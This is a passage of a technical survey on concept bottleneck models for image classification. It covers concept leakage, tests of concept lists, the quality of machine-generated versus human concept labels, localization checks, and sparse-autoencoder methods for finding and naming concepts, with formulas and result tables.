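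VLG-CBM's lead may also be flawed, because the detector searches each training photograph only for concepts listed for that photograph's class. The concept labels therefore already depend on the class the model is meant to predict. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a source of leakage. It also extends NEC to count the concepts that contribute to a single decision.

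### Testing a concept list before training

Tapli and colleagues built models on ImageNet100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, with meaningless concepts. One list held 2,500 random strings of letters, and another held terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Models with a linear concept layer reached more than 85% accuracy with either list. Their framework, CBM-Suite, is designed to detect such lists before training and to make accuracy depend on the choice of concepts.

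The test assumes that a relevant list contains a few concepts that fit a given image much better than the rest. A model such as CLIP scores the image on every concept. After standardizing the scores, the test keeps the 100 highest, turns them into shares pⱼ that add up to 1 with a softmax, and computes their entropy,

H = − Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

H is log 100, or about 4.61, when all 100 shares are equal, and lower when a few concepts dominate. A second version first averages the scores over all images of a class.

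The results depend heavily on which model does the scoring. The table compares CLIP with SAIL, a newer image-and-text model. GPT-3 generated the relevant concepts for ImageNet100 and the Places365 scenes, while those for the bird dataset are human-labeled attributes.

| Scoring model and dataset | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL, ImageNet100 | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
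| SAIL, birds | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| SAIL, Places365 | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| CLIP, ImageNet100 | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| CLIP, birds | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| CLIP, Places365 | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the relevant ImageNet100 concepts are as concentrated as an even spread over 39 of the 100, and the Roman law terms are as concentrated as an even spread over 90. With CLIP, the test barely distinguishes the two lists, and it gives Roman law terms a slightly better score than real bird attributes for describing birds. These figures contradict Tapli and colleagues' claim that the test consistently separates relevant from irrelevant concepts across models. Since most CBMs of this kind get their scores from CLIP, many builders would need a second model to run the test.

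The second part of CBM-Suite replaces the linear concept layer with two layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This network learns to reproduce the scoring model's concept scores from the backbone's features. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered its accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points, whereas the linear version's accuracy hardly changed. The concept names therefore matter more than in the linear version, but the model with random strings still classified well over half of the photographs correctly.

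The extra layer lowers the model's accuracy even with good concepts. The third part, distillation from a linear probe, recovers some of the lost accuracy.

| ImageNet100 | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear concept layer | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Nonlinear concept layer | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The probe reached 91.30%. On Places365, distillation raised the nonlinear model from 33.64% to 35.44%, still 12 points below the probe. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models need further checks for leakage. The concern is reasonable because distillation trains the final layer to imitate a model that uses no concepts.

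### A penalty for long lists

In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that NEC requires changes to training and extra tuning. They propose a score that anyone can calculate for a finished model. With yes-or-no concepts, telling l classes apart takes at least k = ⌈log₂ l⌉ of them, which is 8 for the 200 bird species. For a model with m concepts, concept-efficient accuracy is

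CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β,

and they set β to 0.25. A model that used only the minimum of eight concepts would keep its full accuracy as its score. LaBo's bird model has 10,000 concepts, and log₈ 10,000 is about 4.43, so its accuracy of 66.8% becomes a CEA of 46.1%. The penalty grows slowly. Going from 500 to 1,000 concepts lowers the score by less than 3% of its value.

Their own model, PS-CBM, shortens the list by letting related classes share concepts. GPT-4o receives each class's name with a few photographs and lists visible features. The method then merges concepts whose CLIP scores follow almost the same pattern over the training images, and limits how many unshared concepts each class can have. In the CIFAR-10 model, airplanes and birds share "two wings", while only birds have "a beak". The table shows averages over 11 datasets with CLIP's ResNet-50.

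| Model | Accuracy | Number of concepts | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 72.8% | 7,900 | 51.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 72.9% | 718 | 55.2% |
| Yan's method | 73.4% | 873 | 56.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.2% | 732 | 57.0% |
| PS-CBM | 78.3% | 545 | 59.0% |

PS-CBM is also more accurate than the linear probe on all 11 datasets. If its concept layer is linear, as in most of these models, the two layers together are equivalent to a linear classifier on the same features. The improvement would then have to come from how training selects the weights, because the concepts can't add information that the features lack. PS-CBM also labels a concept as present only in photographs of classes whose concept lists include it, so its concept labels depend on the photograph's correct class, as VLG-CBM's do.

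Zhao and colleagues cite the random-word experiment as a reason to distrust long lists. But CEA depends only on a model's accuracy and its number of concepts, so a short list of meaningless concepts scores as well as a sensible list of the same length if the models are equally accurate. By their formula, the 512 random phrases from Yan's team get a CEA of 49.2% on the birds, and the 512 GPT-3 attributes get 51.4%. The random phrases also score higher than LaBo's 46.1%, though the two results use different versions of CLIP.

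## 2024 to 2026: checking that a concept's score means what its name says

A low NEC or a short concept list can expose some meaningless models, but neither shows that the unit called "red beak" responds to red beaks. Knab and colleagues separate a concept's semantics (which property the name refers to) from its grounding (how the model detects that property in the data). A language model can supply sensible names, but the grounding usually comes from CLIP or another vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. A concept layer trained on such a model's scores also learns its mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires human labels, which these methods were designed to avoid.

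### Machine labels compared with human ones

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on three datasets with known concept values. Shapes3d contains computer-drawn objects with 42 concepts for color, size and shape, and the label is whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses", and the label is gender. The third is the bird dataset with its usual 112 concepts.

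Every model used the dataset's own concept list, so odd concepts generated by a language model can't explain the results. LaBo and Label-free CBM took their supervision from CLIP. VLG-CBM took it from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text phrases. A simpler model used LLaVA-Phi3, a small chat model that accepts images, to label every concept yes or no in every training image.

In the table, the first number is precision, the share of a machine's "yes" labels that match the human ones. The second is recall, the share of human "yes" labels that the machine found.

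| Source of labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP's figures are generous, because the team used human labels to set each concept's cut-off between "yes" and "no".

The shapes got the worst labels, although they look like the easiest task. Debole and colleagues suspect that drawn images differ too much from the labeling models' training data. The wording may also contribute, since the list has eight sizes from "miniscule" to "enormous" and doesn't define "slightly big". The list for faces includes "attractive" and "big nose", on which people also disagree. All three labeling models are small by the standards of late 2026. The team left out larger ones because they need more computing power, so these figures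 don't show how good machine labels can be.

Models trained on these labels often predicted the class well anyway. The next table gives the F1 score for the label, which combines precision and recall, and the AUC for the concepts, where 0.5 is guessing. The figures come from a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*. (The first paper's concept scores, also called AUC, go as low as 0.17 and are probably areas under a different curve.)

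| Model | Shapes: label, concepts | Faces: label, concepts | Birds: label, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.69, 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.98, 0.66 | 0.27, 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.91 |

On the bird images, Label-free CBM identified the species almost as well as the CBM with human labels, although its concept scores were no better than guessing. On the face images, all three machine-supervised models predicted gender better than the human-labeled CBM, even though their concept scores were much less accurate. Their scores for concepts such as "necktie" must have carried other information about gender to the label predictor.

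Debole and colleagues switched off Label-free CBM's filter for poorly matched concepts to keep the lists equal, so the model may do better in normal use. LaBo normally uses 10,000 concepts for the bird images and did far worse with these 112. This fits the argument about long lists.

### Leakage and entanglement

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first ℓ concepts, one using predicted scores and the other true values. With gap_ℓ for the first classifier's F1 score minus the second's,

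LEAK = (1/kZ) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0),

where Z is 1 minus the second classifier's average F1 score and keeps the result at or below 1. Concepts that barely correlate with the label should predict it poorly, so an early gap is suspicious.

For disentanglement, a random forest (a set of decision trees) learns to predict the true concepts from the learned scores. Let P_ij be the share of score i's total usefulness that goes to predicting true concept j. Then

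D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij.

This is 1 if score i helps with a single concept and 0 if it helps equally with all k. LaBo and Label-free CBM averaged 0.28 on the shapes, which is roughly the value they would get if each score helped equally with 15 of the 42 concepts. Even a high value doesn't show that a score matches its name, because the formula doesn't depend on which concept the score helps with. The team therefore also used the oracle impurity score, which compares how well the learned scores predict other concepts with how well the true values do.

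The CBM with human labels had the best disentanglement and impurity scores on all three datasets, but not always the lowest leakage. VLG-CBM's leakage was 0.06 on the shapes and 0.92 on the faces, compared with 0.18 and 0.41 for the human-labeled CBM. Low leakage can mean that a model captures little information about the label, which is likely for VLG-CBM on the shapes.

The paper's figures only partly support its abstract's claim that concept accuracy and quality "are not strongly correlated". Across 75 trained models, concept accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, so models with more accurate concepts usually did better on both of these quality measures. Leakage was unrelated to either measure but rose with label accuracy (correlation 0.64). The 75 models are five repeats of 15 combinations of model and dataset, so they provide less evidence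 than 75 independent models would.

### Concept labels from an object detector

Srivastava and colleagues designed VLG-CBM to get better concept labels by requiring a location for each one. The method has six steps:

1. Ask a language model for the visual features of each class, as in Label-free CBM.
2. Run Grounding DINO on each training photograph with the list of features for that photograph's class. The detector returns boxes, each with a phrase and a confidence.
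3. Keep only boxes with a confidence above 0.15, and drop any concept that has no box left in any photograph.
4. Set a concept's label to 1 in photographs where it has a box and to 0 in all others.
5. Train the concept layer to predict these labels from the backbone's features. For some examples, crop the photograph to one box and use only that box's concept as the target.
6. Freeze the concept layer and train a sparse final layer on its rescaled scores.

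With an average of five concepts per class, VLG-CBM reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about 13 points above Label-free CBM and 3 points below the standard network. On the bird dataset, absent concepts made up 0.56% of the top five reasons in its explanations, compared with 23.1% for Label-free CBM. Crowd workers slightly preferred VLG-CBM's explanations, with an average rating of 3.33 on a scale where 3 was a tie.

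A box can support the claim that a photograph contains an object or a part, such as a conical bill, but not a claim about what the part is for, such as that a claw is "used for digging". Srivastava and colleagues expected the detector to filter out non-visual concepts, but Debole and colleagues found "a loud caw" and "loud, rasping voice" in VLG-CBM's bird vocabulary. These concepts got through because step 3 keeps any concept that has at least one box in one photograph.

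The detector's confidence is also not a good guide to which boxes are right. Srivastava and colleagues compared its labels with the bird dataset's human ones and found a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.97. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.87 but left precision at about 0.71, so the labels it removed were right about as often as those it kept.

Debole and colleagues measured a precision of 0.97 for the same detector on the same dataset. Step 2 may explain the difference. If the detector searches only for features on the species' own list, and the human labels are decided by vote and shared by every bird of a species, almost every box will count as correct. The 0.97 would then mostly reflect the rule for choosing phrases. That rule helps much less on the shapes and faces, where the two classes share most concepts.

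The same rule creates wrong labels when a list is incomplete. If the language model lists "red body" for the cardinal but omits it for the scarlet tanager, every photograph of a red tanager gets the label 0 for "red body", and the unit learns to detect cardinals.

### Whether the score comes from the right part of the image

A unit called "black tail" should respond to the tail. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues' saliency maps suggested that bird concepts often depend on parts other than the ones they name. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with models that output a map for each concept, checking whether the map's highest point was close to the right body part. With species-level labels, it was for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the models mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%, but the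 models still rarely found tails (8%) or legs (4%).

CLIP's scores have a similar problem. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compares three groups of photographs: some of a class with a certain part visible, some of the same class where that part isn't visible, and some of a class that lacks the part.

| | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Class without the part |
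|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The score depends on whether the class normally has the part and hardly at all on whether the photograph shows it. The photographs without the part include more close-ups, which tend to raise scores, so the test may be a little too harsh.

Their repair, CHILI, uses the fact that CLIP's score is approximately a sum of contributions from each attention head (a component that combines information across the image) at each patch of the image. It weights every head by

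w = average of 1 − e^(−α·IoU),

where IoU is the overlap between the head's active patches and a mask of the concept, divided by their combined area. Heads that respond to the surroundings get little weight. The AUC for telling visible parts from hidden ones rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, but only from 0.485 to 0.533 on the birds. Classification accuracy fell by less than one point on every dataset. CHILI needs no retraining, but it does need the masks, so it replaces one kind of annotation with another.

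Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, found that VLG-CBM did worse on such tests than Label-free CBM, even though VLG-CBM learned from boxes. They used GPT-4o to check whether the concepts that contributed most to a prediction were present in the image. They also marked the parts by hand and checked whether the region behind a concept's score included the right part.

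| Model | Birds: present, right region | Cars: present, right region | Skin disease: present, right region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 44.7%, 65.3% | 59.3%, 38.3% | 46.8%, 86.6% |
| VLG-CBM | 68.2%, 53.8% | 68.9%, 20.9% | 50.5%, 64.8% |
| LCBM (Jeon and colleagues) | 76.6%, 72.4% | 65.5%, 71.6% | 53.3%, 84.6% |

VLG-CBM turns its boxes into labels for whole images and uses their positions only for cropping, so a unit can still learn to recognize a black wing from the bird's head. When Jeon and colleagues blacked out the part a concept describes, VLG-CBM's scores kept 90% of their value on the birds and 99% on ImageNet animals.

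LCBM adds a prototype, or typical feature vector, for each concept. CLIP compares small patches of the image with the concept names, and training then pushes each concept's score to depend on the patches most similar to its prototype. When the relevant part of the bird was no longer visible, LCBM's concept scores kept 79% of their value, which is better but still high.

Another option is to build the regions into the model. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) describes a bird model with a separate attention map for each of 12 parts, and reports 88.9% accuracy. Its maps show that the model sometimes attends to the correct part but still gets the color wrong. The skin images also show that a correct location doesn't guarantee a correct concept. Label-free CBM's regions included the lesion 87% of the time, but fewer than half of its leading concepts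 were present.

### What 340 labeled images can buy

*Concepts Worth Having* combines a vision-language model with a small number of human labels. CLIP may give the wrong score for "striped wing" on a particular photograph and still place photographs of striped wings near one another in its feature space. The method, VH-CBM, therefore ignores CLIP's text scores and spreads human labels from each labeled image to its neighbors. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from nearby examples and also estimates its own uncertainty. The influence of one image on another depends on the distance between their feature vectors z and z′:

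K(z, z′) = α² exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ² ).

The value is close to α² for two nearly identical images and falls towards zero as the images become less similar. Training adjusts α and ρ for each concept. A linear layer then learns to predict the class from the resulting concept scores, using the class labels of the whole training set.

The experiments started with 40 fully labeled images and added five rounds of labels, each with as many labels as 60 fully labeled images. In each round, people labeled the most uncertain concept values, which for the faces were 2,340 of the 3,705 values in the 95 images the program drew. The table shows concept AUC.

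| Model | Shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary CBM, 340 labeled images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labeled images | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary CBM, all images labeled | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On three of the four datasets, even an ordinary CBM with 340 labeled images predicted concepts more accurately than any of the machine-supervised models. Most of the improvement on those datasets comes from having human labels, and the Gaussian process adds another 1 to 8 points. With features from DINO, a vision model trained without text, a simple linear probe on the same number of labels did as well as VH-CBM on the face and skin lesion datasets.

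VH-CBM's advantage is clearer in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, concepts given a probability of 70% are present about 70% of the time. VH-CBM's calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on every dataset, while the ordinary CBM's was above 0.3 even with all the labels. Users need well-calibrated probabilities to decide which scores to double-check.

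For the bird dataset, labeling 112 concepts in each of 340 images requires about 38,000 labels, compared with 1.3 million for the full dataset. At the 0.7 seconds per concept that Shin and colleagues estimated, the smaller set takes about seven and a half hours to label. However, results on the birds may overstate how well the method works. A random set of 340 photographs covers about 160 of the 200 species, and if the labels are the usual ones, set by majority vote for each species, a model that recognizes one of these species can output its concept labels without detecting each concept in the image.

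### Medicine as the test case

Machine supervision failed most clearly on the skin lesions. LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM had concept AUCs between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.57, so a doctor would have learned almost nothing from their concept scores. With 340 labeled images, about 5% of the training set, VH-CBM reached 0.88 with CLIP's features and 0.92 with DINO's, compared with 0.91 for the CBM trained on all 7,000 images.

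This result is weaker evidence for medical CBMs than it first appears. The seven "concepts" in this dataset are types of lesion, so the model makes a diagnosis and then classifies it as malignant or not. It doesn't score the visible signs, such as irregular streaks, that a dermatologist could check against the picture. It is not known whether a few hundred labels would be enough for such signs. Labeling 340 of the 2020 knee x-rays for all ten findings would take radiologists 3,400 readings, compared with more than 360,000 for the full set.

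Hand annotation seems worth paying for when the images are specialized, or when people will act on individual concept scores or correct them. For sorting everyday photographs, where only the class matters, machine-supervised models often predict well enough without it. Larger vision-language models will probably narrow the gap, but a hospital can check this on its own images only by comparing the models' labels with a doctor's. A fair comparison requires images that weren't used in training, so the smallest sensible budget covers two sets of labels, one for training and one for testing.

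## 2024 to 2026: finding concepts inside the network and naming them afterwards

Most of the methods so far start with a list of concept names and then look for something in the network that matches each one, but sometimes nothing does. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models had proposed "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which doesn't occur in the dataset.

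Since 2024, several groups have reversed the order, first finding directions that the network already uses and then looking for words to describe them. This guarantees that the network can detect every concept found, but some directions may have no good name, and the concepts a user cares about may be missing. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* reports that such concepts were often missing, and that most of the units found this way were hard to interpret, hard to use for steering a model's output, or both.

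### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because networks learn more patterns than they have units. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites a feature vector a as a sum of a few vectors from a long, learned list. It first computes a hidden layer,

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b) + b_E),

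and then rebuilds the features from it:

â = W_Dᵀh + b.

The hidden layer is usually several times longer than a. Each hidden unit has its own dictionary vector, a row of W_D, which is the direction the unit adds to the features when it is active. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖₂² + λ‖h‖₁,

averaged over the images. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, and it pushes most of them to zero, as the elastic net does with weights. Training needs no labels.

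Because of the penalty, a combination of features that occurs often tends to get its own unit. Suppose many photographs show striped fur and have the features (1, 1), and every dictionary vector has length 1. Two units that each cover one coordinate would both need an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. One unit pointing along (0.71, 0.71) would need an activation of only 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. People may not have a word for the combination, since the loss doesn't involve words.

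### Naming CLIP's units with single words

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built a CBM called DN-CBM from an SAE in three steps:

1. Train an SAE on CLIP's features for CC3M, a collection of about three million web images. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the SAE has 8,192 units.
2. Compare each unit's dictionary vector p with CLIP's text vectors T(v) for the 20,000 most common English words, and name the unit after the closest word, argmax_v cos(p, T(v)). (The printed formula has a minimum, but the text describes the highest similarity.)
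3. Train a linear classifier with a sparsity penalty on the units' activations.

The first two steps happen only once, and every classification task then uses the same named units. The table gives accuracy in percent with CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| DN-CBM | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
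| LaBo | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |

These accuracies are weak evidence that the names are right, because a dense final layer could rebuild CLIP's features from the units and nearly match the probe's accuracy, as it can when the concepts are a long list of random words.

The method always picks the nearest word in the vocabulary, even if it fits poorly, so the names depend heavily on which words are included. Two units were both called "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Rao and colleagues got the more precise names by adding those two terms to the vocabulary. When they removed the word "bridge", the units were named "prague" and "lisbon".

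To test whether users could edit such a model, Rao and colleagues used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. In training, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. The model could use only five concepts per class, and the "waterbird" concepts were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Deleting the concepts that weren't about birds raised accuracy on a test set with mixed backgrounds from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy on waterbirds shown on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. But each remaining concept was a kind of bird, and "gull" does little to explain why a bird is a waterbird. Rao and colleagues attribute the SAE's failure to find finer concepts, such as body parts, to the size and content of CC3M.

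### Writing an image as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, also break CLIP's features into a short sum, but they use a fixed list of word vectors instead of learning one. Rocchi-Henry and colleagues class SpLiCE as mainly a way to interpret CLIP, since it doesn't train a classifier. The list holds the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, minus near-duplicates. With these text vectors as the columns of C and the image's vector z, SpLiCE solves

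min over w ≥ 0 of ‖Cw − z‖₂² + 2λ‖w‖₁.

The entries of w are the concept scores, and Bhalla and colleagues usually choose λ so that 5 to 20 scores are non-zero. They rule out negative scores because "not a tiger" gives little information about a picture. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its space, so the team first subtracts the average image vector from z and the average text vector from each column, then rescales the results to length 1.

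Under this formula, each word's weight depends on the other words in the vocabulary, unlike its ordinary CLIP score. Suppose an image's vector equals the vector for "dog", and "puppy" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to "dog" (an invented number). CLIP's scores would be 1 for "dog" and 0.9 for "puppy". With λ at 0.2, SpLiCE gives "dog" a weight of 0.8 and "puppy" a weight of zero, because including "puppy" would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty.

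The chosen word can still be wrong. For example, "doll" was among the top seven concepts for ImageNet's kimono pictures, although all of them showed real people. But because nobody has to think of the concepts in advance, the method can reveal unexpected content in a dataset. It listed "swimwear" and "bra" among the ten most common concepts for CIFAR-100's "woman" class, and Bhalla and colleagues then found that at least 70 of the class's 600 pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

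When CLIP classified images using only the class names, replacing its vectors with sums of 20 to 35 words lowered accuracy by 0 to 9 points on four datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy rose considerably once the class names joined the vocabulary, because few short phrases describe a class as specific as American Staffordshire terrier. But the explanation of a prediction can then include the class name it is meant to explain. The sums of words were often no closer to CLIP's original vectors than sums of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vectors contain much that isn't meaning. This is plausible, because real words did far better than random vectors at classification, but it leaves a large part of each vector unexplained.

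### Concepts suggested by an autoencoder

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, combine the two approaches. Their method, PCBM-ReD, uses an SAE to suggest concepts and then writes each image as a sum of those concepts' text vectors:

1. Train an SAE on CLIP's vectors for the task's training images, and collect the 20 images that activate each unit most.
2. Have a language model that accepts images describe each one. A second language model then proposes ten concepts that the descriptions share.
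3. Have the second model rate each concept from 1 to 10 for being visible and useful for the task, and keep those rated above 6.
4. Add concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors. Skip any whose text vector is a weighted sum of those already chosen.
5. Write each image vector as I = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + ε, where cⱼ is the text vector of concept j. Discard the remainder ε and train a linear classifier on the sum.

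On the 11 datasets that Yang and colleagues used for LaBo, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 85.72% for LaBo, 83.39% for the method of Shang and colleagues and 87.38% for a linear probe. With CLIP's smaller ResNet-50, PCBM-ReD averaged 76.88% over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset, compared with 74.49% for DN-CBM, 73.71% for VLG-CBM and 77.01% for the linear probe.

PCBM-ReD's sums are much longer than SpLiCE's, which helps to explain these results. Gong and colleagues tune the number of non-zero weights per image, starting their search at 650. The image vectors have only 768 coordinates, so a sum of that length can rebuild almost any of them, whatever the concepts mean. PCBM-ReD's zero-shot accuracy fits this explanation, since it was within 0.3 points of CLIP's own on all 11 datasets.

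The tests with shorter lists are better evidence for the concepts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset, accuracy had almost stopped rising by 300 concepts. With the same selection method, concepts derived from the images also gave higher accuracy than concepts a language model had written from class names.

### Extracting a trained classifier's own concepts

All three methods need CLIP in their standard form, although Gong and colleagues outline an extension of theirs that uses CAVs. De Santis and colleagues designed theirs, M-CBM, for any trained image classifier. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) introduced it to a general audience in March. It has four steps:

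1. Train an SAE on the classifier's features, and remove units that are almost never active.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a unit, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it, half of them chosen for their similarity to active ones. Ask for a short name that isn't a class name, and merge names that mean the same.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, shown in grids of 25.
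4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, and a sparse final layer on top of it.

De Santis and colleagues include step 3 because they consider a name "only a hypothesis" about what an SAE unit does. The finished model replaces the SAE units with new ones that have learned to match the names, to the extent that GPT-4.1's labels are correct. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

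To compare models fairly, the team limits how many concepts explain each decision. NEC counts non-zero weights per class, so an NEC of 5 leaves a model with three classes at most 15 concepts. That may be too few when images of the same class look very different, such as a peeled pineapple and pineapples growing in a field. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead multiplies each concept's score by its weight, ignores the sign, and counts how many of the largest products are needed to reach at least 95% of the total. For example, if the products were 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the count would be three. NCC is this count averaged over all images and classes.

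The table shows accuracy in percent at an NCC of 5. For VLG-CBM, the object detector searched every photograph for every concept. This removes the leakage from class-specific labels but would have taken about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| VLG-CBM, every concept searched | 69.12 | 64.55 | – |
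| Label-free CBM | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21 | 35.38 | 46.71 |

DN-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet drops from 72.9% without the limit to 46.7% with it. CLIP's features can't account for much of this drop, since a linear probe on them reaches 73.3%. Five general-purpose concepts seem too few to identify one of 1,000 classes. On the birds and skin lesions, DN-CBM is also at a disadvantage because the other models' backbones were trained on those classes.

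M-CBM's lead matters most at this strict limit. On the bird images, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when three to five concepts explained each decision, but about the same accuracy with ten or more. Even at the strict limit, random words did much better than guessing, so some leakage remains. De Santis told MIT that black-box models "still outperform ours", and they lead by 3 to 7 points in the table.

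### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Checking 2,648 concepts by hand would take a long time. *AnyBottle*, from October 2026, describes a method that selects a much smaller set from an SAE and names the concepts only after selecting them. It begins by training a teacher, an ordinary classifier without concepts, on the same backbone. A weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far then tries to reproduce the teacher's outputs, and R is the part it gets wrong. Each round looks at the images with the largest errors and finds regions that influence the teacher but not yet the concept model. Among the concepts active in those regions, it adds the one with the highest score

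sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖₂ / ‖cⱼ‖₂,

where cⱼ lists concept j's activations across all images. The score is high if the concept is active where errors remain. On ten everyday ImageNet classes, for example, round 11 added a toothed chain, which helped the model recognize chainsaws.

Selection stops when the concept model is about as accurate as the teacher, or when adding concepts no longer helps. The final classifier then trains on randomly shortened versions of the list that always keep the concepts chosen earliest. This lets it use fewer concepts on easy images. It was more than 90% confident about one gorilla picture after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a picture of a polar bear.

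| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Accuracy minus teacher's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday ImageNet classes | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

Label-free CBM, DN-CBM and two other methods used more concepts on all but one of these datasets. The models have different backbones, so only each model's gap to its own teacher is comparable. On skin lesions, DN-CBM had a smaller gap but needed about ten times as many concepts.

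Choosing concepts from the SAE at random gave an average of 231 concepts and an accuracy 2.1 points below the teacher's, compared with 145 concepts and 0.4 points for the full method. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy comes from the skin-lesion dataset. On the other five datasets, random selection was on average about as accurate as the full method but used more than twice as many concepts.

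The selected concepts also depend on the teacher and the SAE. If the teacher relies on a misleading cue, the method will look for a concept that reproduces it. If the SAE lacks a useful concept, the method can't add it. With an SAE trained only on general images, accuracy on the skin lesions was 12.4 points below the teacher's. Training the SAE further on the task reduced the gap to 2.2 points.

### Names that fit only the strongest examples

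These methods usually name an SAE unit after the images that activate it most. A unit whose 20 most strongly activating images all show zebras might be called "stripes" but also respond weakly to fences and tall grass. Those weak responses also affect predictions, even though nobody looked at them when choosing the name.

Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 15 of their SAE units and 9 of CLIP's original units. The raters found the SAE units more consistent and better named, but they saw only the 12 images that activated each unit most strongly, so their ratings can't refute the objection. A second test compared the model's labels with human labels on ordinary photographs of scenes. The model and people agreed on 18.3% of the "yes" labels that either gave, compared with 22.0% when CLIP scored the attributes directly. Agreement was low even though the researchers had taken the concept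 names from the dataset's own list of attributes and tuned each concept's cut-off on separate images.

Gong and colleagues showed 39 volunteers test images, each with the concepts that contributed most to the prediction. Volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's explanations above LaBo's overall, though not for food images, which the language model struggled to describe without naming the dish. This study tested the concept names on new images, but only where the prediction was correct and the concept had a large effect on it.

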